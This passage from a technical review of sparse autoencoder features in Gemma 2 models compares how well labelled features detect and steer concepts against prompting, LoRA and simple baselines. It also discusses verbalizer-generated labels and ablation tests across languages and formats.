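then subtracted the same quantity for the unmodified model. The feature for "primary" scored 0.000005. A feature that promotes "hair" scored 0.81, although its input score was 0. With moderate steering, it led the model to write about a girl in a crowd with messy hair.

In samples of 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, few had high scores on both measures. Input scores were high in the first half of the model, and output scores rose in the last third. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both. Liu and Deng found that features in those layers were the most involved in attention, which may partly explain the low scores.

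Features with higher output scores steered better. Without selection, steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained 0.5 to 0.6 promoted tokens on average. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4, while removing random features made no significant difference. The improvement is partly expected, because the output score and the steering measure both count the same promoted tokens. Neither uses the feature's label, so checking whether the text fits a description of the concept would be a more independent test.

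### SAE features against simple baselines

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *AxBench*. They treated 500 Neuronpedia labels for each of four SAEs on Gemma 2 models as concepts, then compared each labelled feature with other ways to detect the concept or make the model write about it.

For detection, GPT-4o mini wrote texts that contained the concept. The negatives included texts that used a related word in a different sense. The detection metric was ROC-AUC. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scored 0 overall.

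| Method | Detection (ROC-AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in a prompt | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.62 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Counting words | 0.91 | not applicable |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |

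The detection results are a useful check on labels because they test each feature on text written from its own label. The labelled feature did much worse than a classifier that only counts words. But when Wu and colleagues used 144 examples to search for the best feature for each concept, the SAE did about as well as that classifier. So the SAEs usually had a feature that could detect the concept, but it was often not the one with the label. Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels, which they say often focus on individual words and miss more abstract concepts.

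A feature that was better at detection was no better at steering. Stronger steering also made every method worse at following instructions.

Arad and colleagues repeated the steering test on Gemma-2-9B and removed features with low output scores. The scores for two layers show where the improvement came from:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original result | 0.19 | 0.14 |
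| SAE features, repeated without selection | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| LoRA, original result | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Prompt, original result | 1.08 | 1.07 |

Arad and colleagues report that selecting features improved steering two to three times. But at layer 31, most of the increase was present before any selection. They suggest that their sample of instructions or unstable ratings from the language model could explain this. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because selection removes the concepts whose features steer badly, while the LoRA score covers all the concepts.

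Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a later reply, *Steering LLMs?*, by changing the labels. They ran Gemma-2-9B on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features that fired often on posts with a particular tag and rarely on other posts, and used the tag as the feature's label. After further filtering, they kept the 50 best matches for each forum. On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though not as well as prompts.

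They didn't run LoRA on the new labels, and prompts also scored higher with tags than with Neuronpedia labels. A topic like baseball may simply be easier to write about than many of the original concepts. (They also say that the benchmark used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues say that they chose it separately for each concept.)

Another of Jørgensen and Hansen's comparisons is harder to explain by easy labels. They kept the Neuronpedia labels and compared features selected by their method with random ones. The selected features steered better, even when the selection didn't use output scores. This seems to conflict with Arad and colleagues' view that activations are little help in predicting which features will steer well, but the two studies used activations differently. Arad and colleagues checked whether a feature fires on the same words that it promotes, while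 Jørgensen and Hansen checked whether it follows a topic through a whole post. A feature that follows a topic may well be more useful for writing about it than one that recognises a single word.

### Labels from a direction alone

Researchers can also label a feature without example texts or promoted tokens. SAEVerbalizer, described earlier, does this with a model trained for the purpose. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced *natural language autoencoders*, which consist of two language models trained together. The verbalizer describes an activation vector in words, and the reconstructor predicts the vector from the description. If the prediction is accurate, the description must contain much of the information in the vector.

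Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, gave a verbalizer the decoder direction of a single SAE feature and got a coherent description. This was surprising because verbalizers are trained on complete activation vectors, which combine many features, and the training data had probably never included a single feature's direction.

Such labels are attractive for features with few examples, or with examples only in English. A disease feature's label, for example, would not depend on how much Serbian text the browser's collection contains. But the label could still reflect the verbalizer's training. A language model can also write a fluent description of almost any vector, whether or not the description is accurate.

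Several checks would help to validate the labels. A researcher could give the verbalizer random directions, to see whether its descriptions of real features are any more specific. The reconstructor could test whether a description leads back to the right direction, but the two models learned together and may rely on wording that means something different to a human reader. The label therefore also needs independent tests:

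- whether the feature fires on new texts that fit the label and stays silent on close negatives
- whether a judge can use the label to recognise text steered with the feature

A label could pass the second test and fail the first, because the verbalizer never sees the encoder weights.

### What successful steering leaves open

Successful steering shows what adding a feature's direction causes, but not that the model normally uses the feature in that way. It therefore doesn't confirm the feature's label, although Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that it does because steering is a causal experiment.

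The row $\mathbf{u}$ of the output matrix that produces the logit for "hair" is a direction that does not come from an SAE. Adding $\alpha\mathbf{u}$ to the model's final vector raises that logit by $\alpha\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert^2$, ignoring normalisation. The model will write "hair" if $\alpha$ is large enough, even if nothing like $\mathbf{u}$ ever appears in its normal activity.

Researchers also tend to steer with values far above a feature's natural activations. To compute their output score, Arad and colleagues add 60 times the chosen direction when the strongest feature on a token has an activation of 6. Jørgensen and Hansen clamped features at values from 100 to 575 on every token, including the marker at the start of the text, whereas a typical feature fires on few tokens. Later layers were never trained on such vectors, so their response may reveal little about ordinary text. With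 very strong steering, even the "hair" feature only made the model repeat the word "hair".

Evidence of a feature's normal role should come from text that activates it without intervention. If removing a disease feature in such text makes disease words less likely, and removing a control does not, the disease feature contributes to the model's predictions about disease. Steering can add evidence if the researcher keeps the activation within the range seen in ordinary text and checks that the effect grows steadily as the activation increases.

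### Interventions across languages and formats

A feature that doesn't fire on a text contributes nothing to the model's output on that text. Ablating it changes nothing, because $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ in the ablation formula is already zero. If a disease feature doesn't fire on a Serbian sentence, the model can't be using it to continue that sentence, whatever the feature does in English. Miss rates across languages and formats therefore also limit how widely a feature can affect the output.

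Steering can test a feature on text where it doesn't fire. If a disease feature never fires on Serbian, a researcher can still add its direction to the model's activations on a Serbian prompt, and the model may start writing about disease. That would show that later layers can use the direction in a Serbian context, but not that they normally do.

The tokens a feature promotes are some evidence of how it behaves across languages. Liu and Deng found a feature that promotes "your" and its equivalents in Thai, Lithuanian and Korean. Arad and colleagues examined one that promotes forms of "have" in English, Greek, Dutch and Italian. But the calculation gives the same list of tokens for every prompt, so we can't tell from it whether Liu and Deng's feature would promote the Korean word or "your" in a Korean sentence.

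Brinkmann and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by removing shared grammatical features, but this evidence doesn't show whether a single content feature has the same function in every language. The steering tests by Gur-Arieh and colleagues and by Arad and colleagues started from English phrases such as "I think" and "In my experience,". For formats, Mei and Ma intervened only on their classifier.

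A direct test could use sentences about disease in English, Serbian and JSON, each cut off just before a word that depends on the disease. The researcher would ablate the feature in each version and measure how much less likely the correct word became. The results should include sentences where the feature didn't fire, for which the effect is zero, because leaving them out would make the feature look equally important in every version. Also ablating neighbouring features would show whether a different disease feature has this effect in Serbian.
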